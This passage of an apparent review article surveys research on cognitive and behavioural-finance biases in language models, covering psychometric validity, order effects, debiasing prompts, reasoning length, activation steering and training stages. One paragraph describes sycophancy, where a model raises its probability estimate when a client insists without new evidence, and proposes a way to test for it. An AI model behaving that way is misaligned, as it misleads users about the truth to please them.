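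If real differences in the trait dominate, respondents who score high on one kind of item should score low on the other. The correlations for five personality traits ran from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people. Among the models they ran from +0.61 to +0.81, because models that favoured one end of the scale did so whatever the statement said. If ρ is this correlation, the share of the differences between respondents that comes from such a habit is

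$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_b^2}=\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

where the two variances measure how much respondents differ in the habit (b) and in the trait (t). The share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

The 81–90% is a share of the differences between models, not the extent to which habit determines any one model's answer. The share is also high when the models barely differ in the trait. If all 56 maximised expected payoffs, their attitudes to risk would be identical, and any small preference for a letter would account for all the variation. But the habit was often large in absolute terms too, and larger on the risk tests than on the personality questionnaire. It was weaker in the ten commercial models. The other 46 were open models that had to produce an option directly, so the figures may not apply to a model that reasons first.

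Meyer and colleagues also show why Cronbach's alpha, a common check on reliability, can mislead. Alpha rises when answers to different items go together. It reached 0.85 to 0.96 on tests with nearly all items scored in the same direction, but fell sharply on balanced tests, in one case to −0.52. A tester who saw only the high figures would think the models had a stable trait.

Some evidence supports using human tests on models. The clinical questionnaire that *MindShift* uses has a built-in index of inconsistent answers, and models that scored above the cut-off set for people did give untrustworthy results. However, the index mainly catches erratic answering, so a model whose answers are always biased in the same direction could pass.

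Strict invariance may also be too demanding. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in models, points out that a well-known index of human values fails this requirement across countries, and that the index's creator rejects the requirement. This is a fair objection to holding machines to a standard that people don't meet. But the index's failure also makes comparisons between countries doubtful, and it doesn't make comparisons with machines any more reliable.

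It is also unclear what the group of "models" would be. To estimate a loading, researchers need many respondents who differ in the trait, and Sühr and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether a model counts as one individual or as a population. Researchers can't simply pool different models. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had four models answer a 44-item personality questionnaire in the role of particular people, described by their demographics. Between any two models, 16 to 22 items had significantly different loadings.

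Tests of belief errors are much less exposed to these problems because they compare the model's answer with a correct one. If a model says that Jack is 80% likely to be an engineer whatever the base rate, it is wrong, whether or not it shares a trait with people who make the same mistake. A tester needs invariance when combining several answers into a score for "representativeness", or when reporting that a model is as loss averse as a typical investor.

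### A scale for people and models

Zhou (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment Deciphered*, presents the Cognitive Bias Assessment Scale, a questionnaire meant to work equally well for people and AI models. It has 72 everyday scenarios covering 58 biases. Zhou validated it on 330 people, then gave it to Baidu's ERNIE 3.5 and two DeepSeek models.

The human evidence is reasonable for the overall score, which correlated with established tests of reasoning and decision making. It is weak for individual biases. With 72 items and 58 biases, at least 44 biases have only one item each. The reported alpha of 0.714 is also less impressive than it looks, because alpha rises with the number of items. If k is the number of items and r their average correlation,

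$$\alpha=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With 72 items, an alpha of 0.714 requires an average correlation between items of only 0.03. The items have very little in common, which is understandable in a scale that covers 58 different errors, but it makes a single total score hard to interpret.

Zhou does not report testing the scale for invariance between people and models, and three models would be far too few for such a test. The claim that the scale is validated for both therefore rests only on human data.

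The main comparison has a related weakness. Zhou found that response patterns varied more among people than in models, with a standard deviation of 16.68 against 4.95 to 9.78, and concluded that models are rigid. But the human figure reflects differences between people, while a figure for one model can only reflect differences between its own runs. One person who took the test repeatedly would probably look rigid too. Zhou also found that the scale's five dimensions correlated more weakly in models. These correlations would be low in repeated runs of any single model, since there is no reason to expect random variation on one question to match random variation on another.

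### Errors missing from the human list

The simplest omission from the catalogue is the effect of the order in which options are listed. Psychologists treat this effect as a nuisance and randomise the order to cancel it out, but in a working system it is a fault. If software lists shares alphabetically and the model favours the first few, clients will end up with too much money in companies whose names come early in the alphabet.

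Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with users at the expense of the truth, is another error with no exact category in behavioural finance. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin propose measuring it by whether a correct answer changes under pressure. A tester could ask for the chance that the star fund manager has real skill, which is 23%, and then have the client insist that the manager is brilliant without offering new evidence. Any rise in the model's estimate would be sycophancy. The closest category in finance is herding, which involves following other investors, whose trades may at least contain information.

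Hallucination requires a different kind of score. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin borrow signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two situations apart from the willingness to act. Suppose a tester asks about figures in a company report, and the report contains only half of them. One model gives a figure for 98% of the questions the report can answer and for 84% of those it can't. Another gives one for 50% and 16%. The usual measure of the ability to tell the two kinds of question apart is

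$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Both models score about 1. They are equally good at recognising a missing figure, but the first has a much lower threshold for answering. It probably needs a stronger instruction to admit ignorance, while better reading would help both.

The omission most important for markets is identical errors across copies. Barberis's filter for the human list was that an error must affect many investors in a correlated way. If N investors each make forecast errors with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation r, the standard deviation of the average error is

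$$\sigma\sqrt{r+\frac{1-r}{N}}$$

With 10,000 investors and a σ of 10 percentage points, the average is off by about 0.1 points if the errors are independent and by about 7 points if r is 0.5. When thousands of clients use one model, even a quirk that no human shares can pass Barberis's filter. Reusens and colleagues cite early evidence that updating a model can shift the market shares of the products it buys, whereas human biases don't change for everyone at once. A test battery for models should therefore record the version tested and report how often different models make the same mistake.

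### Human items with no clear counterpart

Some questionnaire items written for people assume that the respondent has a body or a life. Meyer and colleagues give the example "I like to go to parties". A model can endorse "I worry about the future", but Lin points out that anxiety in people presupposes a lasting self that a threat could harm. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a study in which models refused to answer about 30% of the items on standard human scales.

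Questions about money avoid parties and worries, but several of the finance categories still make assumptions about the respondent.

| Category | What it assumes about a person | What a model has instead |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic discounting | Waiting for money is unpleasant | Two dates in a prompt |
| Disposition effect | The investor chose the share and remembers its price | A purchase price in a prompt or file |
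| Belief perseverance | The investor formed an opinion some time ago | Earlier text in the conversation, or nothing in a new one |
| Overplacement | The person belongs to a group of peers | No agreed group: other models, earlier versions or people |
| Overprecision | The person can state a range for an uncertain figure | The same ability |

Overprecision applies to models almost unchanged, because the test compares stated ranges with outcomes. The top three categories can still describe what a model does with the information it is given, and that may be all a client needs. Hyperbolic discounting is the most doubtful category, because a model that prefers 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow receives the money on neither day and so isn't impatient in any obvious sense. It may still be giving bad advice if it recommends that choice to a client.

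### What would count against each view

| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | A bias found on one question also appears in new wordings and in practical tasks | The pattern disappears when the story or the option order changes |
| Probe | Questions about human biases reveal faults that ordinary accuracy tests miss, although the causes differ | The questions don't help predict faults in use, or the causes turn out to be the same as in people |
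| Revalidation | Human questions relate to traits differently in models, and tests made for models predict behaviour better | The questions work the same way in both groups, or the new tests predict no better |

The behavioural view can't be wrong as a pure definition, because it applies the name wherever the pattern appears. It can be wrong only when its supporters expect the pattern to carry over to new situations, and Binz and Schulz found early evidence against that. In their version of the four-card test, GPT-3 picked the right cards, A and 7, but it picked A and K when they listed the same cards in a different order. They concluded that such problems alone couldn't show that GPT-3 would pass for a human participant.

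A review by Tang and Kejriwal (2024) found that models show some human biases and lack others. This result doesn't favour any of the three views, since even the behavioural view doesn't require a model to have every human bias.

Meyer and colleagues' findings support the first half of the revalidation view's prediction, but early evidence goes against the second half. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used a questionnaire written for language models, and the models' descriptions of themselves still didn't match their behaviour. The problem may be asking models about themselves at all, even with questions written for them. Tests that require a choice avoid this problem, though they still need balanced options.

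Loss aversion would be a good case for comparing the views directly. Researchers could measure λ in several dozen models, balancing the order and labels of the options, then measure the same models' selling prices for objects and their treatment of losing shares. If the three measures were correlated across models, the human category would be useful for describing machines, whatever its cause. If they were unrelated, testers would do better to report each one separately, under a plainer name.

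## What changes the scores: instructions, longer reasoning and training

Testers can change one thing about a model and repeat the same questions to see whether the change reduces a bias, and sometimes to learn what caused the bias. The easiest thing to change is the prompt.

### One sentence about being rational

Bini and colleagues began their questions with a sentence asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Averaged over the twelve models, the share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preferences and 3.3 points on beliefs. The gain on beliefs is only weakly significant, which isn't surprising because expected utility is a rule for choosing and doesn't help with base rates. With gains this small, most of the human-like answers remained. Asking the model to think of itself as a real-world retail investor instead lowered the share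 of rational answers by 3.9 points on preferences and made no clear difference on beliefs.

Bini and colleagues also looked at how the sentence works. Models that received it labelled their reasoning as analytical 11.4 points more often, and answers with that label were about 40 points more likely to be rational. Once the analysis controlled for the label and the model's stated confidence, the sentence had practically no effect of its own. The answer template asks for the choice first and the label last, so the label can't have caused the choice. The sentence might make models calculate, or models may just call an answer analytical because it looks analytical.

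### Why a warning can backfire

Bini and colleagues then tried two longer additions on the three prospect theory questions, comparing each with the one-sentence persona. One was a four-step procedure for calculating the expected utility of each option from the investor's total wealth. With this procedure, rational answers fell by about 10 points, which was not a statistically significant change. If the answer template stayed the same, the models had to choose before writing out any steps.

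The procedure also leaves something open. It requires a utility function that flattens out, but doesn't specify which one, or how much the investor owns. With logarithmic utility, an even chance of winning 110 dollars or losing 100 is worth accepting only if

$$(W+110)(W-100)>W^2,\qquad\text{that is, if } W>1{,}100$$

A model that assumed wealth of 1,000 dollars could follow all four steps correctly and still refuse the bet, and its answer would count as human-like under the scoring rule.

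The other addition was GPT-4o's summary of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, followed by an instruction to avoid the mistakes the paper describes. Rational answers fell by about 29 points and human-like ones rose by about 20. The rest of the change was a rise in "other" answers, which would include those from a model that overcorrected, for example by gambling on the gain and taking the certain loss.

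Bini and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload. Imitation is at least as plausible. The model read a long summary of human behaviour followed by a one-sentence warning not to copy it, and Yechiam and Tarabeih found that GPT-4o became more loss averse after reading an abstract about loss aversion. A tester could separate the explanations by giving the model, in separate tests, the summary alone, the warning alone, and an unrelated text of the same length. The size of the drop is also uncertain because it comes from only three questions.

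The result matters because a warning is a natural thing to write. To prevent loss aversion, a bank might tell its assistant that investors feel losses about twice as strongly as gains and that it must not make this mistake. But the warning could make the assistant more loss-averse. Anyone who uses such a warning should run the same test with and without it.

*CogBias* also found that general advice can make models less accurate. Its debiasing prompts, which told models, for example, to think carefully and rely only on objective facts, lowered accuracy on judgement questions by 4.4 points. The same approach greatly reduced the habit of picking the first option listed, improving a measure of independence from position by 40.5 points. A model can ignore the order of a list as soon as a prompt asks it to, but advice to be objective doesn't tell it how far to correct an estimate.

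### Longer reasoning

If biases come from quick, intuitive answers, reasoning for longer should reduce them. Kraishan tested this with 30 questions from the battery by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, availability, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing project because of what one has already spent). Kraishan kept the questions fixed and varied the limit on reasoning across seven models from four families. Each reasoning model was compared with a related non-reasoning model or, for GPT-5.1, with the same model with reasoning turned off.

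The limits did not work as intended. The table shows how many tokens the models actually spent on reasoning, on average.

| Model | Limit 0 | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

GPT-5.1 reasoned for the same length at all three limits above zero, so reporting only the limits would have wrongly suggested three levels of reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, reasoning could not be switched off.

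No model's bias fell reliably when the model reasoned for longer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reasoning models' average bias was 0.031 higher than that of the models they were compared with, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.074. The interval includes zero, but a reduction large enough to be useful is unlikely. Anchoring was as strong with the longest reasoning as with none.

The scoring may hide some improvement, however. Kraishan counts a shift in either direction as bias, and notes that a model maximising its expected winnings would get a strongly negative score on loss aversion. If reasoning led a model to calculate which gamble was better, it would look more biased on five of the thirty questions. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 also largely set their own reasoning length, so their results show a correlation rather than the effect of deliberately changing that length.

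A correlation between longer reasoning and lower bias can also mislead. *Value Leakage* (2026) examines whether models' values distort their numerical estimates. On eight of nine questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was less biased when it reasoned longer. But most models reason longer when their first estimate falls on the unwelcome side of a threshold, and that starting point could explain both the extra length and the lower bias.

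Kraishan's result seems to conflict with Ge and colleagues' finding that reasoning models come close to maximising expected payoff. The tasks probably explain most of the difference, because arithmetic can settle a choice between Ge and colleagues' lotteries but not how much of a budget a manager should spend on social media. Even with lotteries, more explanation wasn't always better. Most models moved closer to maximising expected payoff when Ge and colleagues asked for a one-sentence explanation, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid part of that gain.

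Reasoning can also strengthen a fault unrelated to risk, which is preferring an option because of its position. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, four small models explained their reasoning before choosing. The estimated position preference rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, rose in two other models, and reversed direction in the fourth. The models' choices also became more consistent overall, so part of the increase may only reflect less noise.

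Kraishan tried a simple alternative, an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five questions that tested it, though the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The average reduction was only 0.015, against an average anchoring score of 0.163, so more than 90% of the bias remained.

### Changing activity inside the network

As a model processes a prompt, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers for every token. *CogBias* tries to find the part of this activity that corresponds to a bias and remove it, a technique called activation steering. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that mentioned the same mental shortcut. One prompt encouraged the model to trust it and the other discouraged this. The average difference in activity between them gives a direction v, and the software subtracts a multiple of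 it while the model is answering:

$$h'=h-\alpha v$$

Here h is the layer's normal activity and α sets the strength of the change.

A simple classifier used the activity to identify which kind of prompt the model had read, with an average accuracy of 97.8%. This is weaker evidence of a "bias direction" than it sounds, because the classifier may have been detecting a difference in wording. One prompt in each pair said that a shortcut was useful, and the other said that it was unreliable. The pairs were still more alike than those in an earlier version of the experiment, where the classifier had merely detected whether the prompt contained a debiasing instruction.

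Steering reduced the share of biased answers by 26–32% in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, from a baseline that *CogBias* sets at 0.5. But subtracting random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions reduced it by only 1.6% more. A direction learned from one family of biases worked about as well on the others, which *CogBias* interprets as a sign that the biases share a broad structure. Another possible explanation is that any sufficiently large disturbance makes biased answers less regular.

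Another reason for caution is that the researchers tried 31 steering strengths at three layers with 100 questions per family, so some of the improvement at the best settings could be luck unless it holds up on new questions. Steering can also reduce general ability. Llama lost less than one percentage point on average across 25 tests, but Qwen lost 19 points when steered against judgement biases, which a bank would be unlikely to accept to make its assistant less prone to anchoring.

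### What training contributes

Bini and colleagues conjecture about why larger and newer models had more human-like preferences but more rational beliefs. Preferences may have become more human-like partly because developers increasingly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. More training data and computing power may have helped the models find the statistical facts behind the belief questions. Bini and colleagues didn't test either explanation, and their comparison couldn't do so because the newer models differ from the older ones in size, data, design and feedback training all at once.

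Experiments that vary one stage of training are more informative. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) found that instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, strengthened some biases. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) asked whether such biases come from the instruction data or from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. They tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times per combination, and compared the results on 32 biases.

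Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

For each model, *a* is its average distance from the others in its group and *b* is its average distance from the nearest other group. Grouping the models by pretraining gave an average score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Pretraining was therefore the stronger influence, but it left most of the variation unexplained, since a perfect grouping would score 1. A second pair of models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, gave the same ranking.

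This doesn't mean that instruction tuning matters little. Every model in the comparison had received some, so the experiment compares two sets of instructions, not tuning with no tuning. Scores from before and after each model's original tuning show large changes:

| Bias | OLMo before | OLMo after | T5 before | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for certain outcomes | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
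| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Most scores were near zero before tuning and far from zero afterwards, sometimes in opposite directions. The swap suggests that pretraining largely determines the direction of the bias, while tuning makes the bias appear. But the models are small and old, and none of this involved human feedback.

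In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) trained Mistral 7B on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, the qualities that feedback training usually aims for. The original model mostly described itself as risk-neutral. After training on all three qualities, 98% of its answers were risk-averse, and it put less money into shares. Instructions to love risk did not easily reverse the change.

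Training for good conduct can change a risk preference that nobody meant to change. But caution isn't the same as a human-like preference. A uniformly cautious model would take the certain option in both Problem 11 and Problem 12, which Bini and colleagues score as rational. It would also refuse to risk 100 dollars to win 110, which they score as human-like. GPT-4 did the reverse in every run, gambling on the loss in Problem 12 and accepting the bet, so caution from training can't explain its answers.

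The largest study is evidence against the conjecture. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured how well models predicted them. Models straight from pretraining predicted people better than the same models after instruction tuning or training to reason. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for reasoning, but it appeared in every model family. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction tuning grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Later training may cause the gap by making answers less varied than people's, but Binz and colleagues found that this could not be the only cause, because the tuned models were also worse at picking the most likely human response.

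Meanwhile, the models straight from pretraining kept getting better at predicting people. This suggests that pretraining supplies the human-like behaviour and later training removes some of it, the opposite of what Bini and colleagues propose for preferences. But the evidence covers many kinds of experiment, and an average over all of them could hide an exception for choices between gambles.

Ge and colleagues tested those same choices in open models after each stage of later training. They found that direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, had no systematic effect. Training for mathematical reasoning had the clearest effect, making choices more rational. The study used only three pairs of lotteries, but its results and those of Binz and colleagues together leave little support for the conjecture about feedback.

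The conjecture about scale and beliefs remains largely untested. The cleanest comparison in the study by Bini and colleagues is between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, which differ in size but have similar designs and training data. A proper test would need a series of such models, all answering belief questions they could not have memorised.

### Retesting and reporting

A bias score describes one version of a model under one set of instructions, so a firm should repeat the test whenever either changes. It also needs enough answers to notice a difference. Suppose a model answers rationally half the time and a new prompt raises this by four points, about the gain from the rational-investor sentence. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly

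$$n\approx\frac{2\times 0.25\times(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.04^2}=2{,}450$$

independent answers for each version of the prompt. A hundred runs before and after would usually miss it.

The test should cover the whole system clients will use, including its standing instructions, earlier messages and data sources. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) added a user message containing biased reasoning before the test question. Average bias rose by 0.022 to 0.051 in six of eight models, from starting levels of 0.34 to 0.44, and fell by 0.064 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most of the increase came from the presence of an earlier message rather than its biased content, so a tester also needs a version of the test with a neutral message. The form of the data also matters. Ge and colleagues found that all the leading models they tested moved away from the payoff-maximising rule when given a list of past payoffs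 instead of stated probabilities, and an investment system is more likely to receive past returns than exact odds.

Anyone who corrects a model's risk preference should state which preference they want instead. "More rational" isn't specific enough, because expected utility theory allows many attitudes to risk. Developers can already train a model towards a particular attitude. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), training Gemma-4-31B to seek risk raised its agreement with risk-seeking answers from 51% to 96%.

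*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) describes a more exact method. The developer surveys the client, chooses a utility function that fits the client's answers, uses it to label the better option in many pairs of lotteries, and trains the model on those labels. This worked more reliably than prompts, with or without examples. Prompts alone changed the model's attitude in the right direction but not by a controlled amount, and prompts with examples gave unstable results.

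A stated target also lets the tester detect overcorrection. For a client with logarithmic utility and 50,000 dollars, a bet with an even chance of losing 5,000 is worth taking only if the possible gain exceeds about 5,556. A model acting for this client should refuse the bet if the gain is 5,200 and accept it if the gain is 6,000. If training has made the model refuse both, a test that rewards only caution will score the change as an improvement.
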